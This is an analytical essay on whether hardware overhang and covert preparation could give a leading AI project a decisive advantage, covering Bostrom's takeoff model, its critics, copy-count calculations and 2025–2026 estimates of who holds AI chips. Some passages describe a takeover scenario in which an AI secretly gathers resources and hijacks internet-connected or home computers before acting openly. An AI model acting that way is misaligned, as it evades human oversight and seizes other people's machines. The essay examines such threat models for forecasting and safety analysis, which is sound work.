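# Hardware overhang and covert preparation: could they give a leading AI a sudden and decisive advantage?

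## The argument in five steps

A hardware overhang is a stock of existing computing power that someone could quickly redirect to advanced AI once the software arrives or a limit on its use ends. Covert preparation means that an AI system secretly gathers resources or capability before it acts openly. A covert project is AI development that a government or company hides from rivals or inspectors. All three appear in arguments that one AI system, or the people who control it, could get far ahead of everyone else before anyone had time to respond.

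Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. People measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as one multiplication. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed collection into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip, so two chips with half that performance count as one H100e. Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer questions or write code. Many copies of the model can run at once, and their number depends on how much compute is free for inference.

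Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. It is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the overhang argument its best-known form, drew the lines a little differently. Katja Grace's reading-group post on the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), lists his classes as minutes to days (fast), months or years (moderate), and decades or centuries (slow). Speed matters because a government can train experts and negotiate treaties during a takeoff that lasts ten years, but can only carry out plans it already has if the takeoff lasts a weekend.

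### Where the argument comes from

The idea is older than Bostrom's book. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from a forecast by several AI researchers that processors more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that software with human-level abilities would follow within about two decades more. They thought the forecast left out that the speed of the takeoff depends on whether hardware or software arrives last, as Sandberg explains in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their conference talk.

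If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its makers can afford. Little computing power will be left for more copies, and any later growth can go only as fast as people build new hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving for years after it has passed the level that a human-level AI needs. Whoever then finds the missing insight can run many copies, or fast or large versions, almost at once. Sandberg concludes that an optimist about software should expect an early and fairly gentle takeoff, and a pessimist a late and very sharp one. He finds it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

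Sandberg leaned towards the software bottleneck. He wrote that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but that machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suspected that progress depended on rare insights, which ten thousand people working for one year were probably less likely to reach than a thousand people working for ten. He was writing in 2010, before developers found that they could get much better models by using much more compute for training. It is still true that if software comes last, spare hardware will be available, but the idea that machines will sit idle until someone has the right insight now looks less plausible.

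Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon also published a version of the argument before Bostrom did. *Hardware overhang*, a later piece by the research group AI Impacts, defines an overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time someone develops the software, so that a great many such systems probably exist soon after the first. If the software comes while the hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI stays rare.

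### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom put overhangs into a general account of how fast a machine's intelligence might grow, built on one relation:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how little it gains from a given amount of effort. Improvement is fast if effort is large, resistance is small, or both. Nobody has units for any of these quantities, and Bostrom calls the expression merely qualitative. Grace marks it as true by definition, so it can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies how effort and resistance change as the system gets smarter.

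Bostrom adds up the effort contributed by the system itself, the project that builds it, and the rest of the world. Early on, the system contributes almost nothing. At a point he calls the crossover, its contribution overtakes the other two combined, and from then on each gain in ability also adds to the effort behind the next gain. If recalcitrance stays constant, the system's ability grows exponentially.

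It can be faster than that. In one of Bostrom's examples, outside effort is constant and the system doubles in capability every 18 months, which implies that recalcitrance is falling in inverse proportion to capability. If recalcitrance keeps falling this way after the crossover, the next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and the system is a thousand times as capable within 17.9 months. Bostrom offers the numbers as an illustration, and their speed comes mostly from the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier.

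*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) shows what happens if self-improvement instead gets harder as the system becomes more intelligent. Benthall writes the effort as αI + β, where I is the system's intelligence, α is the share of it that goes back into self-improvement, and β is the outside help. If recalcitrance is constant, dividing the effort by it gives exponential growth in I. But if recalcitrance rises linearly with I, because the system finds the easy improvements first and has to search longer for each later one, the rate of improvement levels off at a fixed value. Growth is then linear, and there is no explosion. Benthall adds that Bostrom does not mention that recalcitrance could rise. This isn't quite fair, because Bostrom's chapter discusses diminishing returns and claims only that a fast or moderate takeoff could still happen if recalcitrance rose slightly. Still, the algebra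 shows how much the conclusion depends on the relationship between recalcitrance and intelligence, which nobody has measured.

Spare hardware lowers the resistance to improvement. The owner of a program with human-level abilities can get more work out of it, without understanding it any better, by running more copies or moving it to faster machines. Bostrom reasoned that, in the short run, twice the money buys about twice the computers. He thought that buying hardware for a system that had proved itself might easily add several orders of magnitude of computing power, and that custom chips might add perhaps one or two more. Building chip factories would normally take years, but in an overhang the chips already exist. Bostrom was less sure that extra computing power would make a system think better, rather than just faster or in more copies.

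How far a project can scale up also depends on how much hardware it starts with. In Bostrom's example, a program first runs on a personal computer, and its owner could buy thousands of times as much hardware for a million dollars. A program that already needs a supercomputer is far more expensive to scale, and Bostrom concedes that the first human-level machine might come from such a project. He still judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, though he did not rule out a slow one.

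Benthall's attempt to refute the whole scenario is a useful check on the role of hardware. He looks at one skill, prediction, and argues that a system can improve it only so far by rewriting its own code, because a calculation cannot be more than perfectly accurate or run faster than the machine allows. Further gains have to come from better data and faster hardware, and the system has to get both from outside. His argument therefore has little force against a system with a large stock of chips within reach. It does suggest that acquiring the chips has its own costs, which might rise as the system takes more of them.

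### Grace's objection

Grace thought the chapter's case for a faster takeoff over a slower one was weak. Two of the main reasons for expecting low recalcitrance were hardware overhang and content overhang, meaning existing text, such as that on the internet, that a newly capable machine could suddenly read. In the comments under *Superintelligence 6*, she objected that both overhangs had probably been used up already, and that they were one-off events in any case.

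A comment in the same discussion explains the reasoning behind "used up". If hardware is cheap and helpful, and can partly make up for poor software, it would be surprising if the builders of the first human-level AI weren't already using a lot of it. Likewise, a machine that reads very fast would presumably have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Bostrom's picture works best for an AI that reaches human level without having used any of the easy sources of improvement.

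One commenter in the thread replied that the ability to use these resources might itself arrive suddenly, perhaps because the right algorithm does not work at all until it is complete. The commenter acknowledged that the overhang can't explain this sudden arrival, so it needs another explanation. The commenter also suggested that a human-level AI could earn or steal resources that its makers never had. That would help a small team with little money much more than a government project that already has all the money it can spend.

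The "used up" half of Grace's objection is more damaging here than the point that an overhang is a one-off. Being a one-off matters more for whether growth will continue than for whether somebody could get ahead. A stock of chips can be drawn on only once, so further growth has to wait for new ones, but a single large gain at the right moment might be enough to get ahead. Whether the overhang is used up depends on how much of the world's suitable compute the leading AI projects already occupy, which people can count. Grace did not claim to have shown that a fast takeoff is false, only that the chapter had not made the case for one.

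### The five premises

Stripped of the formula, the argument from spare hardware to a decisive lead needs five things to be true:

1. Spare compute exists.
2. A leader can take it quickly.
3. More compute produces a jump in capability.
4. The jump stays hidden, or it outruns the reaction.
5. The lead yields strategic advantage.

Any one of the five premises can fail while the other four hold. If each has a 70% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about 17%. The 70% figure is invented, but the example shows why a person can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

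Even if spare compute exists, the leader might not be able to get it. The chips' owners have their own uses for them, and some of them may be the leader's competitors. Bostrom expected hardware prices to rise as digital workers used more of the world's installed hardware, although he noted that a project might pay less if no rival had the technology.

A leader might also get the chips and gain little. A thousand more copies of a researcher do not help much if the work has to wait for a slow experiment. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts says it has seen no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely for AGI than the very low base rate for technologies in general, though it treats the question as open. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It*, argues instead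 that intelligence probably has threshold effects, so gradual underlying change can still produce a large difference in what a mind can do.

AI could also make a jump without extra chips through a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the better AI improves it further. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion lack adequate support. If the loop works, a leader would not need spare compute, though it would presumably help.

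The last two premises concern whether others could notice and respond in time, and whether the jump would be large enough to matter. In Bostrom's account, news of a slow takeoff would have plenty of time to spread. News of a moderate one might stay within a small group of insiders, but intelligence agencies that took the prospect seriously would probably be watching the most promising projects. A fast takeoff would be over before anyone could organize a response. Even if no one noticed the jump, it would still have to give the leader what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority to dominate the world.

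Speed and surprise also affect how much a lead is worth. In a comment on Grace's next post, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a thousandfold rise in its productivity. He could imagine a company going from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90% if AI research suddenly and unexpectedly became far more valuable than everything else, but he thought this not too likely. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

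Secrecy and spare hardware can each produce a lead without the other. A company could exploit an overhang openly and rely on speed alone. A government could instead spend years building a hidden data center with chips bought for the purpose. It would need neither an overhang nor a sudden jump, because secrecy would give it time to build its lead gradually.

The routes can also combine. An early example is *future technology merger or trainwreck*, a 2011 blog post that quotes the claim that the first AI will probably start on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needs, and will then find an internet full of other machines to take over. In that scenario, the AI would be collecting spare compute in secret. If it worked, hiding would give the AI time to gather chips, and a large stock of chips would shorten the time it had to stay hidden. But taking over so many computers would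 also make the AI more likely to be noticed.

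## What counts as a hardware overhang

Whether spare compute exists depends on what counts as spare, and people who write about overhangs disagree on this. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that some friends of its author gave different answers when asked what the term meant. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post argues that this is not a useful concept, because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods. Nobody can check such a claim by counting chips, because it depends on software that no one has written.

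### Copies, training runs and pauses

Bostrom and AI Impacts use "hardware overhang" to mean that many copies of a new system can run as soon as the first one works. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) adds that the copies could soon outnumber people and might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds.

Other writers apply the term to training. *Taboo “compute overhang”* suggests that, if the term needs a single definition, there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly make the largest training runs larger. A company that uses a tenth of its suitable chips for its biggest run could make the next one about ten times as large without buying more chips. The larger run would give it a better model, whereas an overhang in Bostrom's sense would let it run more copies of the model it already has.

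People also use "overhang" for hardware that accumulates while a law or an agreement restricts AI development. Compute will keep getting cheaper during a pause, as a commenter on the AI Impacts blog points out, and developers could use the accumulated hardware all at once when the pause ends.

One kind of overhang can exist without the others. Suppose a company puts every chip it can get into one training run. When the run ends, the company can run many copies of the new model, but it can't train anything larger. A company that uses most of its chips to serve customers could immediately start a much larger training run than its last, if it was willing to turn those customers away.

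Another commenter on the AI Impacts blog says that the use of "overhang" to mean many cheap copies has become less common, but still thinks the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it deserves attention. A single training run could produce a capability that nobody had before, and anyone with the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could then run many copies.

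### Before and after human-level AI

A commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* objected that a definition based on training runs has little to do with takeoff. Bostrom was writing about takeoff, or what happens after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. The commenter proposed two separate terms.

A pre-AGI overhang exists if someone could invent an algorithm that leads to AGI before training runs have reached the largest size attainable in the short term. This could be true today if current methods, with some obvious adjustments, can reach AGI with less effort than a Manhattan Project. It could also be true if current methods fall short but researchers have a realistic chance of finding an insight that would make a project of that size enough.

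A post-AGI overhang is the room for improvement that remains once AGI exists. The first AGI will probably use its compute badly. The commenter defines the overhang by comparing that AGI's intelligence with that of a better design trained on the same amount of compute. AI-aided research might find such a design quickly. By this definition, the overhang should be smaller if AGI arrives soon, because the better design would have less compute to use.

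The post-AGI version describes unused efficiency more than unused chips, so it belongs with the software feedback loop. A company could have a large post-AGI overhang even if all its processors were busy. Two people who agree about the hardware can also disagree about whether an overhang exists, because one may be thinking about how to reach AGI and the other about what AGI could do with the machines that produced it.

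### How many copies could run at once?

The argument that copies of an AI could suddenly multiply rests on a simple calculation. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days. The model then needs 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word, and each copy produces 10 tokens per second.

- 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second
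- 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second ÷ 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token ≈ 1.4 × 10⁸ tokens per second
- 1.4 × 10⁸ tokens per second ÷ 10 tokens per second per copy ≈ 14 million copies

The result is so large because training involves far more text than any single copy will ever handle. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* gives the general formula. Learning from a token takes about three times as much computation as just processing it, so the training chips can run the finished model at this rate:

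tokens per second = 3 × number of training tokens ÷ length of training in seconds

The figure of 14 million copies assumes a model that is small for the compute used to train it. The example implies about 420 trillion training tokens. If the model needs two operations per parameter for each token, the usual estimate, it has 200 billion parameters and was trained on about 2,000 tokens for each of them. The post's standard ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, after a model called Chinchilla. At that ratio, the same training compute would produce a model of about 2 trillion parameters, each token would take ten times as much compute, and only 1.4 million copies could run.

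In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), a writer who goes by devrandom did an earlier version of this calculation with real hardware. Meta had trained its Llama 3 70B model on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the chips most developers use for AI). One of these GPUs, an H100, could produce about 2,000 tokens per second running such a model, so at 40 tokens per second for each copy, the cluster could run 1.2 million copies. Devrandom then assumed that the same ratios would hold for an AGI.

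Larger training runs should allow still more copies. According to Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, the compute needed for a single inference is close to the square root of the training compute, though with a lot of variation. If a company uses 100 times as much compute for a training run of the same length, each inference needs only about ten times as much, so the cluster can run about ten times as many copies.

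#### What reduces the number

Memory is one limit that the calculation leaves out. If an H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second in training, the example needs about 145,000 of them. Fourteen million copies would mean almost 100 on each chip, and because an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, each copy would have less than one gigabyte. Copies on the same group of chips can share the model's weights, but each copy needs its own memory for the text it is working on, and longer text takes more. If each copy needed 10 gigabytes for a long task, the cluster could hold at most about 1.2 million copies, even before making room for the weights.

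The chips will probably also work less efficiently than they did in training. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and the processors spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. If they reach a quarter of their training speed, 14 million copies become 3.6 million. A commercial service also needs spare capacity for busy hours, so *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes 50% utilization. But it counts the computation for reading input as roughly zero, because a system can store and reuse most of what it has already processed.

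Reasoning may cause the largest reduction in the number of copies. Many current models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better with more steps. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that if developers reach a level of ability by using 100 times as much inference on each task, the number of copies falls by a factor of 100. Running the original number of copies, each 100 times slower, would produce the same total work per day.

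| Assumption | Copies on the same chips |
| --- | --- |
| Starting example, 10 tokens per second each | 14 million |
| 100 tokens per second each | 1.4 million |
| A quarter of the training efficiency | 3.6 million |
| 100 times as many tokens for each task | 140,000 |
| Both of the last two changes | 36,000 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, an estimate for the human brain | 58,000 |

The brain estimate in the last row leads to similar disagreements about real companies. In the Epoch AI article *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) found that OpenAI had enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. They also calculated that dividing OpenAI's compute by the brain's would give about 100,000 workers, some 500 times fewer. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates only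 6.8 million worldwide in early 2026, with each worker producing 100 tokens per second. The tens of millions for OpenAI alone exceed this worldwide figure, presumably because the two articles define a worker differently.

Forecasts of this kind should therefore include their assumptions. *Counting AGIs* quotes the researcher Tom Davidson's estimate of 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, the author of *Situational Awareness*, who predicts perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. Any of these numbers could be off by a factor of 100 even if the chip count is correct.

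### More copies, faster copies and better copies

Even a correct count would not show how capable the whole collection is. Bostrom distinguished three ways for a system to be superintelligent. It can do what a person does but much faster (speed), combine many smaller minds (collective), or do things that people can't do in practice however long they try (quality). Grace's notes on Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 5* (2014), compare these to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

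Extra chips most directly let more copies of an AI run in parallel. That is very useful if the work divides into independent parts, such as checking thousands of programs for errors, but helps much less if each step depends on the last. In Grace's example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel are only a bit faster than one. In the copies example, one copy takes almost twelve days to produce a chain of reasoning 10 million tokens long, and 14 million copies can't finish that chain any sooner.

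Running each copy of a model faster requires suitable hardware. Devrandom mentions a specialized chip from Groq that could run one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model at 300 tokens per second, compared with the 40 in his calculation. A company can also speed up copies by running fewer on each ordinary chip, but only up to a point. So a stock of chips that would allow a millionfold increase in copies would allow a far smaller increase in speed.

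To improve quality with extra chips, a developer usually has to train a better model or let the existing one think longer. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives a simplified example in which a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP for training and the same amount for inference. Doubling the inference compute doubles output by running twice as many copies. Putting the extra compute into training a more efficient model could give the same increase. Doubling both gives four times the output for twice the total compute. But a chip can't do both jobs at once, so a definition of hardware overhang that counts the whole stock for training and again for running copies counts it twice.

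Commenters on devrandom's post mainly disagreed about whether many copies of an AI could add up to something smarter than one. One commenter asked whether a hundred thousand instances of GPT-4 would make a system as smart as a hypothetical GPT-7, and answered that so far they did not. The commenter expected future AIs to combine much as people do in organizations, which get far more done than one person but aren't much smarter. That was in 2024, and the answer depends on how well a given generation of models can divide up and check work.

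Identical copies do have an advantage over human colleagues. If one copy learns something useful, its developer can send the updated weights to all the others. Another commenter doubted that this would work well across very different tasks, because training a model on one subject can make it worse at another, and models that specialize no longer share the same weights. A defender of the idea replied that developers already train single models across thousands of processors that constantly exchange updates, and that models with the same specialty could still share updates with each other. Neither argument rules out that identical copies might all have the same blind spots.

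Devrandom argued that a million more human-level workers could make a difference even in a world of 8 billion people, because most people are busy keeping civilization running, while the AIs could concentrate on improving AI. A critic replied that if AI research were the most valuable thing to do, many more people should already be doing it. But training a human researcher takes decades, while copying an AI that already has the skill takes very little time, which weakens the reply. The reply does still show that the number of copies matters less than how many of them can work productively on the same problem.

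### Some hard cases

An overhang consists of existing compute that someone could quickly redirect. This excludes compute that hasn't been built, that would take a long time to redirect, or that no one is able to redirect. *Taboo “compute overhang”* similarly says that forecasters should care about how much hardware a lab uses and how much it could use if it wanted, not about the global supply.

A social media company may use thousands of AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Although these chips are busy, they count towards a hardware overhang if they suit the new model and the company could switch them to it within days. The company would lose revenue by switching them, so the size of the overhang depends on how much it is willing to give up. The chips count for a rival only if it can rent, buy or steal them. The same question arises on a larger scale with chips that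 serve chatbots. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, and used them both for research and to serve about a billion people.

**Idle gaming GPUs.** Idle gaming GPUs can be part of an overhang for running copies of an AI, but not for training a very large model. A gaming card usually has much less memory than a data-center chip, and the 200-billion-parameter model in the copies example would not fit on one. If the software were small enough to fit, millions of home computers could each run a copy. They would still be nearly useless for training a very large model, because the processors would have to exchange huge amounts of data over home internet connections. The computers' owners would also have to agree, unless an AI or its operators took over the machines secretly.

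**Factories that could switch products.** A factory that makes phone processors might be able to make AI chips instead, but this doesn't count as hardware overhang because it is capacity to produce compute in the future. The manufacturer would need designs, memory and packaging for the new chips, and then months to produce them in quantity. Only finished chips would help in a takeoff lasting weeks. The delay would hardly matter in a takeoff lasting ten years, because switched factories and even new ones could add a lot of compute in that time.

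Suppose researchers find a method that needs a thousandth of the compute, so that ordinary servers from ten years ago can run human-level AI. This would create a large overhang without anyone making or moving a chip. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Counting hardware is therefore not enough to measure an overhang, because its size also depends on which algorithms programmers know. Publishing the method would benefit everyone with old servers, whereas keeping it secret would multiply the researchers' own effective computing power by a thousand and leave their rivals' unchanged.

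### When the first system is expensive and rare

AI Impacts contrasts an overhang with a case where the first system needs so much hardware that its makers can run only a few copies. In that case, a company might need an entire data center to do the work of a small office.

Reasoning models have made this case easier to imagine. Ord suggests that the first human-level systems could cost more to run than the people they might replace. If they were cheaper than people, their owner could use the profits to buy more chips, run more copies and earn still more, but that loop wouldn't start if they cost more. Governments could then see the system demonstrated, and safety researchers could study it, before it had much effect on the rest of society.

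A company that wants to be first also has a reason to reach a level of ability through long, expensive reasoning before it can train a model that has the ability cheaply. Ord cites earlier work by Epoch AI which found that using ten times as much inference on a task can improve performance about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text), although the benefit often levels off after a few orders of magnitude. For a similar reason, devrandom wrote in a comment in *All of devrandom's Comments + Replies* that his scenario seemed less likely after OpenAI's "o" series of reasoning models, and that a high inference cost at first "would mean much less overhang".

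If human-level AI comes early and needs less training compute, its developer can run fewer copies on the training cluster. But *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* adds that such a small training run would occupy only a small fraction of the world's compute, leaving more compute elsewhere that could run copies. Whether the first system stays rare would then depend on access to other people's chips.

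An AI that needs a lot of computing power might not stay rare for long. If Anyone Builds It describes an AI that needs a significant fraction of the world's computing power but is smart enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon lead to a thousand smarter-than-human AIs that think thousands of times faster than people. To show how much room there is for improvement, the book's supplement notes that a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb. This comparison shows that much more efficient intelligence is physically possible, but not that a few expensive AIs could quickly work out how to build it. Factories would also still have to make the new chips.

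## How much compute a leader could redirect today

AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of this compute. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the AI labs inside Google and Meta, which were probably the five developers with the most compute, together probably used less than half.

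Nobody counts running chips directly, so their number has to be estimated from sales. Epoch AI uses the revenue reported by Nvidia and other chip makers to estimate that they had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Some of those chips were still in transit or waiting to be installed. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, 16 million H100e were running, or 12 million if they take two quarters. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e are about 11% of the higher figure and 14% of the lower one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for China, but the world total should already include them because it is based on the makers' sales.

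### Who uses the chips

In September 2026, Epoch AI published newer estimates for each of the five developers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
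| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of 16 million. If a longer delay between sale and use reduced the total to 12 million, they would be 51% of it, but the delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, which are based on chips sold.

The OpenAI figure has the best evidence because the company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert power capacity into a chip count. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so one megawatt runs about 690 H100e. A megawatt of the newer, more efficient GB200s gives about 1,210 H100e, and OpenAI's likely mix gives roughly 890. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the total from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing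 in 2025, and got 1.64 million H100e.

The other figures are less certain. Anthropic's comes mostly from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running, and its finance chief said around half of its machine-learning compute went to the cloud business. Epoch AI had to guess how much of each half supported DeepMind, and estimated DeepMind's share at 32% to 67%. Meta's split between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements is also largely a guess.

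The companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rented almost all the compute they used. The compute that the five developers don't use probably goes to smaller AI companies, businesses that run freely available models, and AI for images, biology and robotics, as well as advertising systems.

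### What the remaining chips would be worth

Suppose OpenAI had 12.5% of the world's AI compute and took over all the rest. It would then have eight times as much as before. One way to judge a factor of eight is to ask how long OpenAI would need to reach it by growing normally. Its compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and at that rate:

months of growth = 12 × ln(gain) ÷ ln(4)

An eightfold gain in compute is equivalent to 18 months, at six months per doubling. If the five developers together had half of the world's compute and absorbed the other half, each would on average double its compute and gain six months. The same formula applies to less drastic moves.

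| Redirection | Gain | Months of growth at 4x a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI takes everything, from a 12.5% share | 8 | 18 |
| The five take everything, from a 50% share | 2 | 6 |
| The five take everything, from a 38% share | 2.6 | 8 |
| DeepMind takes all of Google's running chips | 2.2 | 7 |
| OpenAI stops serving customers and uses all its chips for research | 2 (research only) | 6 |

The last row assumes an even split between research and customers, which is about what OpenAI had in 2025. At 3x growth a year, the factor of 8 would equal 23 months of growth instead of 18.

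If all five developers doubled their compute, none would gain on the others, because a lead requires one developer to get chips that the others don't. The 18-month figure understates how far ahead OpenAI would be if its rivals had no chips left, but that row is also the least believable in the table. The bottom two rows are much more plausible, since in each case one company could mostly make the decision itself, though it would lose a lot of revenue.

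Grace suspected that the leading projects would already have used up the spare hardware. By this count, they have used much of it. The leading group as a whole could still increase its compute by a factor of two or three, and a single company that somehow took everything could perhaps increase its own by a factor of eight or nine. Bostrom's "several orders of magnitude" would need hardware that does not exist yet.

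The remaining share is also likely to shrink. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share reaches 40% after about two and a half years and roughly 80% after five. Taking over the last 20% would then add only about as much compute as two months of growth. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is growing 3x a year. He finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the supply of new chips is growing more slowly. The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after a surge of faster growth in 2023.

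#### H100e can mislead

An H100e measures a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which is a poor guide to how many copies of an AI the chip can run. Jason Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6x. Agents here are AIs that work through long tasks by themselves, and they need a lot of memory for the text they have already read.

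A Russian news article on the finding, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that Nvidia's Blackwell generation supplied about 73% of the capacity for agents but only 50% of the peak compute. Epoch AI estimates that one GB300 from that generation does the agent work of eight H200s, although a test with a real AI model reached only about half the throughput Epoch had predicted for the GB300. A company that wanted to run many agents would therefore care a great deal about which chips it got, because a large block of older chips could run fewer agents than its peak compute suggests.

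### Why the chips are hard to get

Most of these chips are already under contract. Large cloud customers typically sign five-year agreements, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. A cloud company that wanted to give all its chips to one developer would have to break its agreements with other customers or wait for them to expire.

Price is the next obstacle. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly cost of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year. Recent deals suggest that a buyer in a hurry pays far more. In August 2025, long contracts cost roughly $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. Google has since agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, starting in October 2026, for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI treats as about 280,000 H100e. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour. The comparison is rough because the contracts probably differ in length and in what they include.

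Renting the 14 million H100e that OpenAI didn't use at the end of 2025 would cost about $180 billion a year at $1.50 an hour per H100e, or about $550 billion at $4.50. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Trying to rent most of the world's AI chips would also drive the price far above today's.

Companies also need time to install chips they have already bought. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. Problems with a new generation of chips can cause longer delays. Overheating racks reportedly held up many GB200 installations for months in early 2025.

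Delays grow much longer once a leader needs more compute than the existing stock. Epoch AI estimates almost no lead time for renting up to about $30 million of compute, half a year for buying tens of thousands of GPUs, and one to two years for building a data center. A very large power plant takes two to three years and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. As a rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. That analysis used data up to mid-2025 and predicted that long lead times would soon slow investment, but so far spending has sped up. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the capital spending of Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. More money can pay for more sites at once, but each site still takes time to build.

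Chip factories are short of capacity too. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, said in January that it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. AI chips also need a lot of memory. Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) cites an analyst's forecast that AI will take more than half of the world's memory-chip production in 2026 and 69% in 2027. These shortages, like the shortage of electricity, mainly limit new data centers. A developer that takes over a running data center also gets its memory and power supply.

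### Anthropic rents Colossus 1

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that xAI had built in 122 days, and part of Colossus 2, a larger data center nearby. Colossus 1 has about 230,000 GPUs, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for both, and it was using Colossus 1 by the middle of the year.

The deal shows that a leader can get a very large block of compute within months, even from a competitor. But the circumstances were favorable. Newman thinks xAI had become too minor a player to use the site itself. A rival with plenty of customers would have had less reason to sell.

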